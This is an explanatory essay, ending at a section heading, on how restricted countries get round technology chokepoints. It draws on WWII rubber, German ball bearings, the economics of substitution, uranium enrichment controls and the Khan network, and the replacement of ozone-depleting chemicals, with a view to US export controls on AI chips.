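# How substitution weakens technology chokepoints, and what that means for AI controls

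## What does it mean to get round a technology chokepoint?

A technology chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny it to others. The input may be a machine, a material, software or know-how. Governments have long restricted such inputs to keep rivals from acquiring some capability. Since October 2022, the United States has done so in artificial intelligence (AI) by limiting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. How well a restriction works depends heavily on whether its target can substitute something else to reach the same result, and how soon.

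The United States has itself been cut off from a material it needed. Japanese forces overran Singapore in February 1942 and soon held almost all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, puts the American loss at 97 percent of the natural rubber supply, when tires accounted for about 70 percent of the country's rubber use. Japan wanted the plantations for its own empire and was not running an export control, but the United States faced the same problem as any restricted country.

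The US government tried several remedies at once. It signed purchase agreements with 26 governments in Latin America and contracted for the whole output of Firestone's plantation in Liberia. Congress paid for a program to grow guayule, a desert shrub that also yields latex, and the government financed 51 synthetic rubber factories. Although the country had plenty of petroleum, the government also rationed gasoline and set a speed limit of 35 miles an hour, because less driving at lower speeds wore out fewer tires.

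Latin America supplied about 5 percent of American consumption in 1943 and 1944. Guayule takes four years to mature, and most of the crop was plowed under before it had yielded much. Synthetic rubber did arrive in bulk. Output of the main type rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943 and 670,268 in 1944, according to the Polymer Science Learning Center, an educational site. Yet manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber in almost every product and could not use it at all in airplane tires. By 1944 the dwindling natural stockpile limited what factories could make, and synthetic rubber they could not use piled up. Field concludes that the country would have run out of natural rubber if the war had continued into 1946.

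### The input and the capability

Any judgment about a restriction has to distinguish the *controlled input*, which is what a rule restricts, from the *capability*, which is what the restricted party wants to be able to do. In the rubber case, the input was natural rubber and the capability was moving armies and goods on wheels. The United States kept most of that capability.

The economist Mançur Olson built much of his early work on the gap between them. A column on VoxEU, a site for economic commentary, retells his best-known example. Allied analysts in the Second World War judged that Germany could not make arms without ball bearings. Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt, which held about half of Germany's ball-bearing capacity, but lost many aircraft and crews. The raids had almost no effect on German war production. Engineers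 switched to plain bearings in the many machines where those would work, and the remaining ball bearings went to the few uses that needed them. Meanwhile, the government moved labor and capital into rebuilding the capacity at scattered sites.

Olson concluded that, in general, necessities differ from luxuries in "the type of use", never in the type of good. A rich economy has plenty of unimportant uses for almost anything, and it can give those up first. He thought this had limits. Germany's synthetic oil plants were already a substitute for oil it did not have, and when bombing in the summer of 1944 pushed their output below consumption, Germany had no further substitute. The planners of the Ardennes offensive that December counted on capturing Allied fuel.

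A control can fail even if it cuts off most of a rival's supply of a good, because the rival can send what remains to the military or research program that the control was meant to stop and let ordinary users bear the shortage.

### Four responses

A restricted party that wants to keep its capability has three broad options. *Evasion* means obtaining the controlled input despite the rule, for example by smuggling or through a third country. *Replication* means learning to make the input oneself. *Pathway substitution* means reaching the same capability by a method that needs much less of the input, or none. If these options fall short, the party does without, either by giving up some of the capability or by saving the input for the uses it values most.

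The 1942 speed limit was a form of doing without, and the synthetic rubber plants were a form of pathway substitution. The Liberian and Latin American purchases were closest to evasion, though nobody broke a law. US export rules cover that situation under "foreign availability", a test of whether a target can get the item from other countries in comparable quality and sufficient quantity.

Guayule, a shrub that replaces the tropical rubber tree, is harder to classify. It produces natural rubber, so it is a substitute for the tree but a replication of the material. AI hardware has the same ambiguity. A Chinese company that makes an advanced chip with older machines has found a substitute for the restricted machine and has replicated the restricted chip. Both labels are correct if one states which item each refers to. The distinction matters in practice because the control on machines may block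 every restricted machine while the control on chips fails. The remedies also differ, since more customs inspectors help against evasion but not against a rival who no longer needs the goods.

Targets also have options outside this scheme. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) reviews cases from three centuries and finds that targets seldom gave in or simply suffered the damage, though attackers usually expected one or the other. Targets economized, made things at home and re-routed trade, but they also retaliated, found new allies, or conquered territory that had what they lacked. Japan responded to the tightening American embargo by attacking Pearl Harbor. Some targets adapted early, so restrictions had effects before they were imposed.

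### Where the power to deny comes from

Political scientists call the wider practice "weaponized interdependence", a term from the title of Farrell and Newman (2019). They observe that the networks which carry money, goods and information tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions that let it use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both in bank messaging, but Farrell and Newman argue that on the internet Washington could only watch, because it lacked the institutions to shut other states out. A target that leaves a network by building an alternative escapes surveillance as well as the threat of being cut off.

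*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets three conditions for a chokepoint: one country or a group of close allies holds a dominant market share, buyers cannot find substitutes in the short term, and denial hurts the target far more than it hurts the country that imposes it. A large market share alone is therefore not enough. Medical masks met the first condition in January 2020, when the United States got about three-quarters of its supply from China, but they did not meet the second. Shelves emptied, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Rare earths are harder to replace, because China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's supply and a new mining project typically takes nine years to reach production.

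Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a country's power over those who depend on an input rises steeply as its share of the supply approaches 100 percent. A country that controls 95 percent leaves its target almost no alternative, but its leverage falls quickly if its share drops to 85 percent, because the target then has real options. Most of the dominant country's loss of power therefore comes, they say, as a rival supplier grows from 1 percent of the market to 10, and each further gain by the rival matters much less.

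Ansgar Baums objects in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) that "choke point" has no clear definition and that American officials built a policy on the concept without testing it. He reports that chip industry managers doubt that any chokepoint lasts long. His objection has some force, because officials have to predict whether buyers can find a substitute "in the short term" before the target has seriously begun to look for one.

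### When has a control failed?

People who disagree about whether a control failed often assume different aims. Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* distinguishes three: outright long-term denial, delay, and delay meant to bring a country to the bargaining table. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, wanted the American chip controls to keep "as large of a lead as possible." If a Chinese company produces a comparable chip three years late, at twice the cost and in small numbers, the controls have failed as outright denial but may be working rather well as a way to keep a lead.

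It helps to ask about five separate quantities.

Delay is the time between the date when the restricted party would have had the capability without the control and the date when it actually gets it. The first date is a guess, which is why estimates of delay vary so much. Added cost is how much more the alternative route costs than the normal one. Field estimates that building the synthetic rubber plants and running them for two years cost about $2.16 billion, as much as the Manhattan Project, and that buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million.

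Scale is how much of the capability the party recovers. American rubber consumption fell from about 781,000 long tons in 1941 to 394,000 in 1942, then climbed back to 711,000 in 1944. Announcements tend to blur the difference between producing a laboratory sample and building an industry. Quality covers the ways the replacement performs worse. Making tires from mixtures of synthetic and natural rubber took up to a third more labor.

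The fifth quantity, visibility, is how easily outsiders can notice the new route. Fifty-one large plants are easy to notice. A method that fits into an ordinary building is easier to hide, so it can defeat a control that relies on monitoring even if it is slow and expensive.

A control can do well on one of these and badly on another, and the damage it does is easy to overlook. According to Broadberry and Harrison, attackers regularly expect collapse, and when adaptation prevents it, observers make what the pair think is an equally bad mistake and decide that the attack did nothing. Each round of adaptation uses up stocks and slack, so the next round is harder, and the losses build up unnoticed, mostly in what civilians go without. Broadberry and Harrison also concede that cause and effect are hard to separate. The Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, for instance, had observable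 but fairly small economic effects, and the inefficiency of central planning did far more harm over the same years.

### The arithmetic of a shortage

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. A high σ means producers switch readily. When σ is below one, a shortage of either input is very costly.

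Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024), in *What if?*, used this idea to estimate what Germany would lose if Russian energy stopped flowing, and their *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022) sets out the standard production function with a constant elasticity. Suppose that the restricted input falls to a fraction x of its former amount while all other inputs stay fixed, and that the restricted input used to account for a share s of total cost. Output Y, relative to its former level Y0, is then:

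Y/Y0 = [s·x^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The bracket holds an average of the input that shrank and the inputs that did not, weighted by cost share. The inner exponent sets how much the scarce input affects the average, and the outer exponent converts the result back into units of output. Suppose an input makes up half of all costs (s = 0.5) and is cut by 90 percent (x = 0.1). At σ = 0.5 the inner exponent is −1, so 0.1 becomes 10, and the average of 10 and 1 is 5.5. The outer exponent is also −1, so output is 1/5.5, or 18 percent of what it was. At σ = 1 the exponents involve a division by zero, but the formula has a limit, x^s, which gives 32 percent. If no substitution is possible, output falls by the same 90 percent as the input.

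Here is output for three depths of cut, all with s = 0.5:

| Restricted input remaining | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 71% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 43% | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| 1% | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1% |

When half the input remains, it hardly matters whether σ is 2 or 0.5. When 1 percent remains, a producer with σ = 2 keeps nearly a third of its output, while one with σ = 0.5 keeps almost nothing. Leaks therefore matter most where substitution is poor. At σ = 0.5, smuggling that raises supply from 1 percent to 10 percent multiplies output ninefold. This also lends support to Clayton and colleagues on the gap between 95 and 85 percent control. At σ = 0.5, a target left with 5 percent of its supply makes about 10 percent of its former output, and one left with 15 percent makes about 26 percent.

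The cost share matters as much as σ. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) works through a 20 percent cut in Germany's gas supply. Production drops by 20 percent with no substitution, but by only 2.7 percent with σ at 0.05. The loss is so much smaller because gas made up only about 1.2 percent of German national expenditure. If s were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the formula would give a loss of 17 percent. Reassuring results about inputs with a small cost share therefore do not carry over to an input that dominates the budget.

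The outcome was closer to the optimists' forecasts. Russia cut Germany off in the summer of 2022, and gas use fell by about 20 percent. The economy shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated, while the gloomiest studies had forecast a loss of 12 percent. However, Moll and Schularick were defending their own earlier forecast. Germany could also buy gas from other countries, so Russia never held a chokepoint in the strict sense. Geerolf (2023), in *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo*, argues that the method behind the forecast leans strongly toward predicting small losses.

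Another weakness of the formula, acknowledged in the appendix, is that nobody can measure σ well for very large changes, because they are rare. Economists do not yet agree on whether σ is above or below one for AI research. A single average also hides uses that have no substitute. For example, synthetic rubber could replace natural rubber in bulk, but not in airplane tires.

### Time, and the incentive to look

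Elasticities are usually higher in the long run. In the first weeks of a shortage, a factory still has the same machines, contracts and skills, so it can do little except use less of the input. Within a year or two it can change its process, and over a longer period labor and capital can move to firms that never needed the input. The appendix to *What if?* cites studies finding that a 1 percent rise in the price of energy as a whole lowers consumption by only about 0.2 percent within the first year.

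"The long run" lasted months for masks, but it is closer to a decade for a rare-earth mine. Its length also depends on what people did before the cutoff. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then a young Army major, recommended that the government subsidize 400,000 acres of guayule. According to Field's estimate, planting on that scale from 1935 would have yielded 71,400 long tons of rubber a year from 1939 onward. But rubber prices collapsed in the Depression and the proposal disappeared. In February 1941 Jesse Jones, who ran the government's lending agencies, canceled a plan for synthetic rubber plants because he saw no emergency to justify the expense.

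When an input is cheap and reliably available, alternatives look like a waste of money. Restricting it works like a steep rise in its price, so research into alternatives becomes worthwhile. Economists call this induced innovation. Baums describes an example in the Chinese chip industry. A state fund raised roughly $20 billion after 2014, and another $32 billion followed in 2019, with unimpressive results, partly because Chinese technology companies preferred foreign products that were better and cheaper. The American controls took that choice away, which gave struggling domestic suppliers the customers that subsidies had failed to bring them. Clayton and colleagues, who used language models to analyze company earnings calls and analyst reports, likewise find that Chinese firms responded to the chip controls by increasing domestic research and development. This is evidence of effort, but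 it doesn't establish that the resulting chips will be comparable.

Countries that are not the target also respond. China launched its own cross-border payment system in 2015, the year after Washington sanctioned Russia over Crimea. Fishman concludes that each use of a chokepoint weakens it for the next time. He also warns against tightening restrictions in small steps, because the target starts adapting at the first step and is better prepared for the later ones. Alternatives also tend to outlast the emergency that produced them. For example, the wartime synthetic rubber plants became the foundation of a profitable American industry.

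A strong incentive does not guarantee a result, though. In the 1930s, Germany, Italy and Japan tried to end their dependence on imports in case of a future blockade. They cut the imports they could easily replace. Broadberry and Harrison point out that the remaining imports were increasingly goods these countries could not produce at home at any price, such as oil and high-quality iron ore, so losing one more shipload hurt them more than it would have before the cuts.

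## Did controls on uranium enrichment hold when other methods existed?

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) identifies producing the fissile material as the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon. A country can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the scarce isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors also run on enriched uranium, so a government that builds an enrichment plant to fuel its power stations acquires much of what it would need for a bomb. Supplier countries have therefore guarded enrichment technology more closely than most other nuclear technology.

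Controls on uranium enrichment have had to deal with four methods: gaseous diffusion, the gas centrifuge, electromagnetic separation and laser enrichment. Countries have tried to get around the controls through evasion, replication and substituting one method for another, with very different results.

### When size was the barrier

At first, the size of the effort kept most countries from enriching uranium. The American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered forty-four acres under a single roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. These figures are from Kemp (2014), *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, as quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Diffusion also had strong economies of scale, which, according to *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment*, prevented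 countries without nuclear weapons from even considering enrichment.

This barrier was lower than some officials believed. Around 1960, the director of classification at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) predicted that China would not have diffusion technology "for many years to come." The National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, points out that he was mistaken. China exploded its first nuclear bomb in 1964.

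The centrifuge then removed most of the protection that size had given. The Manhattan Project had considered centrifuges and dropped them because the machines kept breaking down. After the war, captured German and Austrian scientists helped the Soviet Union develop a much simpler machine that ran reliably. One of them, Gernot Zippe, described it to American officials in 1957 and reproduced it at the University of Virginia over the next few years. The AEC then paid its contractor Union Carbide to see how hard the technology was to master, and a team of no more than 15 people mastered it in 15 months.

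Kemp writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would fit in a high-school cafeteria and could supply one bomb a year. He thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. The loss of visibility probably mattered more for enforcing controls than the changes in cost and scale, because such a plant would be harder to spot than Oak Ridge, which nobody could have overlooked for long.

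### What officials expected in 1960

American officials foresaw that other countries might use centrifuges to make weapons material. In 1960, Union Carbide estimated how long different kinds of countries would need to do so. Its revised estimates in 1964 distinguished between countries that knew something about American progress and those that did not.

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of US work | 1964, with it |
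|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with outside help | could not do it alone | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

Union Carbide estimated in 1964 that keeping American results secret would delay an industrial country by roughly three years and an intermediate country by about two. It expected secrecy to stop only the least developed countries, and only if every more advanced country also refused to help them.

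An AEC official judged that 20 to 30 countries besides West Germany and the United States had the skills to develop centrifuges. The Commission's staff accepted that classification could slow the spread of only the newest improvements. They wanted safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade as well. ("Safeguards" are the inspections and accounting by which an outside body checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.)

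Controls were harder to maintain because some of the best work was being done openly abroad. West German and Dutch engineers were developing centrifuges for commercial reasons, and Brazil had already bought several machines. The State Department concluded that Brazil's access was "contrary to U.S. interests", and the National Security Archive treats the case as an early example of what became a general American policy of denial. The United States asked West Germany to classify the technology. In late 1960, Time's *Atoms at Retail* reported the request and said no expert believed regulation could take back knowledge that had spread so widely.

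### Iraq returns to a wartime method

The formal controls came later and relied on lists of items. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 (NPT) allows its members to export nuclear equipment only under safeguards, but it does not specify the equipment. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) describes two informal groups that supplier states formed to fill that gap. The Zangger Committee, formed in 1971, listed the items whose export would trigger safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India's nuclear test in 1974 and adopted a similar list.

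Iraq got around export controls by using an old enrichment method. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors found a factory for electromagnetic separation, which dated from the Manhattan Project and which the nuclear powers had long since abandoned. According to *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times that year, the method was attractive because export controls and intelligence agencies concentrated on modern methods, and because much of what it needed was too common in industry for any government to restrict. A defector revealed the work, which American intelligence may have observed without recognizing what it was.

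This was pathway substitution, though Iraq did not rely on it alone. Inspectors also found European centrifuge technology and plans for an implosion device. Davis and Kay (1992) judged in *Iraq’s Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the electromagnetic factory had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. They estimated that the whole program employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and personnel were worth perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over the decade from 1981.

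Jacques Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that Iraq made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium and no highly enriched uranium. He quotes Robert Kelley, a former inspector for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who called the effort "a spectacular failure" and one of history's most expensive industrial undertakings for the amount of material it produced. The Los Angeles Times article repeated a belief that Iraq would have tested a bomb before the end of 1991. The IAEA concluded in 1997 that, without interruption, Iraq might have had a first bomb from its own material in 1994 at the earliest, and Hymans thinks even that date was too early.

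The IAEA's date is closer to Davis and Kay's than it looks. If Davis and Kay's 18 to 30 months run from the start of the war, they end between mid-1992 and mid-1993, and their estimate covers only producing the material, not building the bomb. The larger disagreement is over whether the program would have overcome its problems at all. This can't be known because the war ended the program. Hymans points out that Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait without waiting for a bomb, and that during the bombing the regime made its leading nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields. Hymans thinks this suggests that Saddam had already lost faith in the project.

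Estimates of the cost also differ. Hymans puts Iraq's spending at roughly a billion dollars, a fifth or less of Davis and Kay's figure, though they valued equipment and personnel and he may be counting something narrower. Even a billion dollars is fifty times Kemp's figure for a small centrifuge plant. Using the old method let Iraq get around the controls as a means of detection, since neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence knew the project's extent before the war, but the method was a poor way to produce enriched uranium.

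The Nuclear Suppliers Group responded by extending its controls to dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also help make nuclear equipment or weapons. These controls are harder to apply because suppliers have to judge whether a buyer will misuse the item and have few ways to check afterward. Different suppliers may also reach different judgments about the same buyer.

### How many countries built centrifuges on their own?

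Kemp argued in a 2014 study that export control lists did not and could not keep the centrifuge itself out of reach. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies, and told MIT News that he had interviewed the technical directors of programs in nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that technology had been a real barrier at first, but that the barrier "slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s", and that nearly any state can now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export rules can restrict.

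Accounts of the study give slightly different totals. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA who broadly agrees with Kemp in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that thirteen of the twenty states did it without outside help. Nextgov's news report *Expert* says that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The two may not be describing the same group. Kemp refers to 21 programs, which fits twenty countries if one had two. On either count, roughly two-thirds of the countries succeeded largely on their own.

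Kemp's explanation is that the technology needed for a weapon has stood still while ordinary industry has caught up with it. A factory that would have been advanced in 1955 was ordinary within a generation. The restricted countries replicated the controlled method, so they did not need to find a new one, and each decade of general industrial progress made this easier. A fixed list of controlled technology therefore becomes less effective over time, even if every government enforces it perfectly.

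Kemp's 2017 sequel in the *Nonproliferation Review*, *Opening a Proliferation Pandora's Box*, traces how usable knowledge of the Soviet-type centrifuge entered the public domain and how nine countries then took up the technology. None of the nine is known to have been seeking a nuclear weapon at the time, but all became capable of making one.

Kemp's count, however, includes only countries that started a centrifuge program, so it leaves out any government that looked at the obstacles and never began. Several of the successes, such as Sweden and Italy, were advanced industrial states, which Union Carbide had expected to succeed anyway. Going from a working centrifuge to a plant is also a large step. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, estimates that developing enrichment on a meaningful scale costs a few hundred million dollars or more,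 and he includes programs that use stolen designs in this estimate. That is at least ten times Kemp's figure, though Kemp's covers a single small plant and Acton's covers the whole development effort.

Acton also finds that few countries have enrichment technology. About 110 states can make at least some of the dual-use components that nuclear facilities need, but he counts only fourteen that operate enrichment plants. Even the United States and France have plants that use centrifuges from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, under terms that prevent the operators from learning the design details.

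Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. He accepts that they force a country to develop its own machines and spend time fixing the resulting faults. He also thinks they limit access to high-performance centrifuges and help against other enrichment methods. In terms of the five quantities that matter for any control, he does not expect outright denial but still allows for some delay, added cost and loss of quality.

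### The Khan network

Many of the most worrying enrichment programs bought their centrifuges, which is odd if any state can build them alone. In the mid-1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco's Dutch plant. Within a few years Pakistan had collected dual-use equipment from a range of suppliers and built a secret enrichment plant. According to the National Security Archive, the United States made only a half-hearted attempt to prevent this because it had other Cold War priorities. Khan's network later provided key help to the secret programs of Iran, Libya and North Korea.

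In Blackford's reading, the affair exposed serious flaws in the controls. Suppliers in Malaysia and South Africa, where the authorities did not apply export rules adequately, took part in the trade. With good designs, newer industrial countries could make some of the most advanced nuclear equipment. The network nearly delivered a complete enrichment plant to Libya, along with a factory for making more centrifuges. Both Libya and Iran were under IAEA safeguards at the time.

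However, Blackford also thinks the network might have had no customers if the controls had been worthless. As NPT members, Iran and Libya could then have bought from established suppliers, but those suppliers had not exported a complete plant for enrichment or reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel) since the 1970s. He adds that failures make headlines, whereas a successful control is usually a mid-level official refusing a license, which nobody hears about.

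The case also shows that evasion can be exposed in a way that replication cannot, because a buyer depends on ships, middlemen and invoices that other governments can find. Western governments intercepted centrifuge parts on their way to Libya, and many people credit that seizure with persuading the Libyan leader to reveal much more of his program, which he then gave up. Kemp names Libya as a country held back by its own political and bureaucratic institutions. Both explanations can be true, because a state that cannot run a research program has to buy its equipment, which leaves it more exposed to export controls and interception than a competent state would be. Kemp also says that technology barriers can make such internal weaknesses worse.

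Arrests did not remove the knowledge that had already spread. Blackford warned in 2005 that the designs and the skill to use them remained in Iran, North Korea and perhaps elsewhere. Acton later listed Pakistan, Iran and North Korea among the countries enriching uranium with technology taken from Urenco, and thought Brazil and India might be doing the same.

### Why did the later projects go so slowly?

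Hymans shows that nuclear weapons projects became slower after 1970, whereas they should have become faster if the means of making a bomb had become easier to get. He counts seventeen "dedicated" weapons projects, meaning those with a clear commitment from the highest political level. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and these took about seventeen years.

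Hymans attributes the slowdown to poor management and gives export controls little credit. He argues that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, by which time the slowdown was already well under way. Money was not the obstacle either, since the countries that failed were on average richer at the start than those that succeeded ($5,520 per person against $3,773, in 1990 dollars). Scientists on the early projects largely controlled their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union, but most of the later projects took place in states where a ruler could overrule or divide the experts at will, and often did. Iraq's scientists began with enthusiasm after Israel bombed their country's unfinished reactor in 1981, but lost it over years of distrustful and domineering treatment. The program also came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers who exploited it.

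China does not fit Hymans's argument easily. It was poor, isolated and in political turmoil, yet it had a bomb nine years after starting. Hymans attributes this to the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his experts from politics. He may be right, but his explanation is hard to test if any project's success can be credited to an exceptional manager. Seventeen cases is also a small sample, and the ten later projects include Iran's, whose outcome he leaves open, and others that ended for reasons besides incompetence, such as war or a political bargain.

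Neither Kemp nor Hymans thinks that controls on technology were the main obstacle. Kemp told MIT News that the remaining "hard part" is knowing how to run a research and development program. They disagree about how many states can do that. Kemp expects only a small subset of future proliferators to have serious trouble, while Hymans expects most developing countries to. They also measure different things. Hymans counts countries that finished a bomb, while Kemp counts countries that mastered the centrifuge, which a government can do without ever trying to build a bomb.

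Kemp observes that most countries with the technical ability to build a nuclear weapon stopped short of doing so, apparently content to have the option. He thinks they valued their economic and political ties more than a bomb, and that norms played a part. Jenkins adds that only nine states are known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining the NPT, and that seven of them chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. The small number of nuclear-armed states is therefore poor evidence that export controls work, because it is due in large part to states deciding not to build a weapon.

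Delay might still be worth having, because a few extra years give inspectors time to find a program and diplomats time to change a government's mind. Leaders may also lose interest or lose power. This is the most defensible case for nuclear controls, and it makes their value depend on other institutions. Blackford worried that export controls might not slow programs in Iran and Libya long enough for safeguards to work. Kemp similarly argues that if technology can only be a temporary hurdle, governments should put more of their effort into addressing the security fears and the desire for status that make states want the bomb.

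### Laser enrichment and the decision nobody examined

The United States had a chance to assess laser enrichment before anyone had used it commercially. In 1999 the company that led American enrichment abandoned the country's own laser program after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2003 it also dropped a process developed by an Australian firm, Silex Systems, which it judged too expensive. General Electric acquired the rights to the Silex process in 2006, and in 2009 its joint venture with Hitachi asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a license to build a full-size plant.

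Acton sets out what a proper review would have had to consider. A profitable plant would show other countries that the method was worth pursuing, which might matter even if every detail stayed secret. The company promoted its process as more compact and energy-efficient than the centrifuge, but both properties could also make a secret plant harder to find. The benefits were easier to identify and went mostly to the company, since enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity.

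No public body carried out such a review. The Commission held that its responsibility for nonproliferation was limited to checking how the company handled classified information, and that the rest was up to the executive branch. The executive branch ignored the matter, and only a few members of Congress took an interest. The only assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process came from the applicant. It was reportedly seven pages long, three of them biographies of its authors. The Commission granted the license in September 2012. More than three years later, the company had still not decided whether to build.

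Acton distinguishes three policies a state can adopt toward a sensitive technology. It can develop the technology and refuse to share it, develop it and sell it under conditions, or refrain from developing it and encourage others to do the same. The United States has mostly followed the third policy for reprocessing since 1976, when President Ford announced a moratorium. It allowed laser enrichment to be developed without deciding whether restraint would have been wiser.

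He does not claim that it would have been. Other countries might have developed laser enrichment from scratch whatever the United States did. If the United States had refused, Silex Systems might also have taken its process to another country, and it was unclear whether the United States could have prevented that.

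## How did industry replace ozone-depleting chemicals?

In 1928, chemists working for General Motors identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants that would not burn and had very low toxicity. Manufacturers sold them first for refrigeration and later for spray cans, foam, solvents and much else. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 nations and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on CFCs and halons, a related group of firefighting chemicals. Governments have since extended the controls to almost a hundred substances.

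This case differs from uranium enrichment because the governments that imposed the controls wanted substitution to succeed. Nearly all of them restricted the same chemicals together, so companies and armed forces could share alternatives openly, and chemical producers could profit from selling them. The case therefore shows how replaceable an "essential" input was when almost everyone was helping to replace it. A country cut off by a rival would get much less help, though it might feel more urgency.

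### What industry predicted

Much of the history comes from people who took part in it. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) was co-written by a former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a former head of the Protocol's secretariat. It reports that between 1976 and 1988 the refrigeration and air-conditioning industry disputed the science, said that replacements did not exist or were dangerous, and warned of serious harm to the economy, health and safety. European aerosol companies also denied that alternatives existed, although they sold CFC-free sprays in the United States.

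Such claims had already been tested with spray cans. In the mid-1970s, cosmetic and household sprays caused about half of the world's emissions of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer. After Molina and Rowland called for a boycott, SC Johnson switched to hydrocarbon propellants and advertised the change. Almost every American company had followed before the federal ban of 1978. The new propellants were flammable, but they cost so much less that Mexico's aerosol industry led the switch there. Customers suspected that the new cans had leaked because they were lighter, so the Mexican government ran advertisements to explain the difference in weight.

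World use of CFCs hardly fell. Producers soon made up for the lost aerosol sales by marketing CFCs for other purposes, and most of Europe kept using them in sprays. In 1987, sprays still accounted for more than a third of global use, weighted in the same way. The American ban had shown that a substitute worked, but companies elsewhere did not have to adopt it.

The refrigeration industry had a better case. In 1987 an EPA team with experts from five countries identified replacement chemicals and estimated that they would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. The most important replacement for car air conditioners, HFC-134a, was not yet in commercial production when the carmakers jointly promised to use it. The industry could not yet buy a replacement in quantity, as it said, but it was wrong to treat this as a lasting obstacle. The higher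 price probably mattered little, because refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or a car, and losing an input does less damage when it makes up a small share of costs.

Andersen and colleagues show that the lack of alternatives predicted by industry did not last. They report industry's warnings without its cost figures, so their account doesn't show how far off the cost forecasts were.

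### Where the old uses went

According to Andersen and colleagues, 99 percent of the controlled substances had gone out of use by 2017. Only 15 percent of the applications that once relied on them had moved to other fluorinated chemicals, mainly hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The remaining 85 percent or so had switched to "not-in-kind" alternatives, which do the same job by a different method (a roll-on deodorant instead of a spray, for example), had contained the chemicals better, or had disappeared because people gave up products they did not need.

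The 85 percent figure is uncertain. Andersen and colleagues cite three earlier works for it, including a 2007 book that Andersen co-wrote, but do not show a calculation. They also describe it inconsistently. In one passage, it is the share of former uses accounted for by not-in-kind methods, containment and doing without together. In another, it is the share of the substances replaced by not-in-kind methods alone. A share of uses could be quite different from a share of tonnes.

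Hydrocarbon propellants make the figure harder to interpret. A note in the paper lists them separately from not-in-kind alternatives such as pumps and creams. But if only 15 percent of uses went to fluorinated chemicals, the hydrocarbons must be in the other 85 percent, which would then include simple swaps of one chemical for another. Because the aerosol market was so large, these swaps could be a substantial part of the total. The figure supports the claim that most users did not need a close chemical relative of CFCs, but it does not establish how many of them changed their process.

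The 99 percent figure has a limit too, because the Protocol's controls do not apply to feedstock, meaning chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026), the Protocol's main body of technical experts, counts about 1.95 million tonnes of ozone-depleting substances produced or imported for such uses in 2024. Countries have ended most of the uses they agreed to control, but factories still make some of the same chemicals on a large scale.

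### Electronics companies stop cleaning

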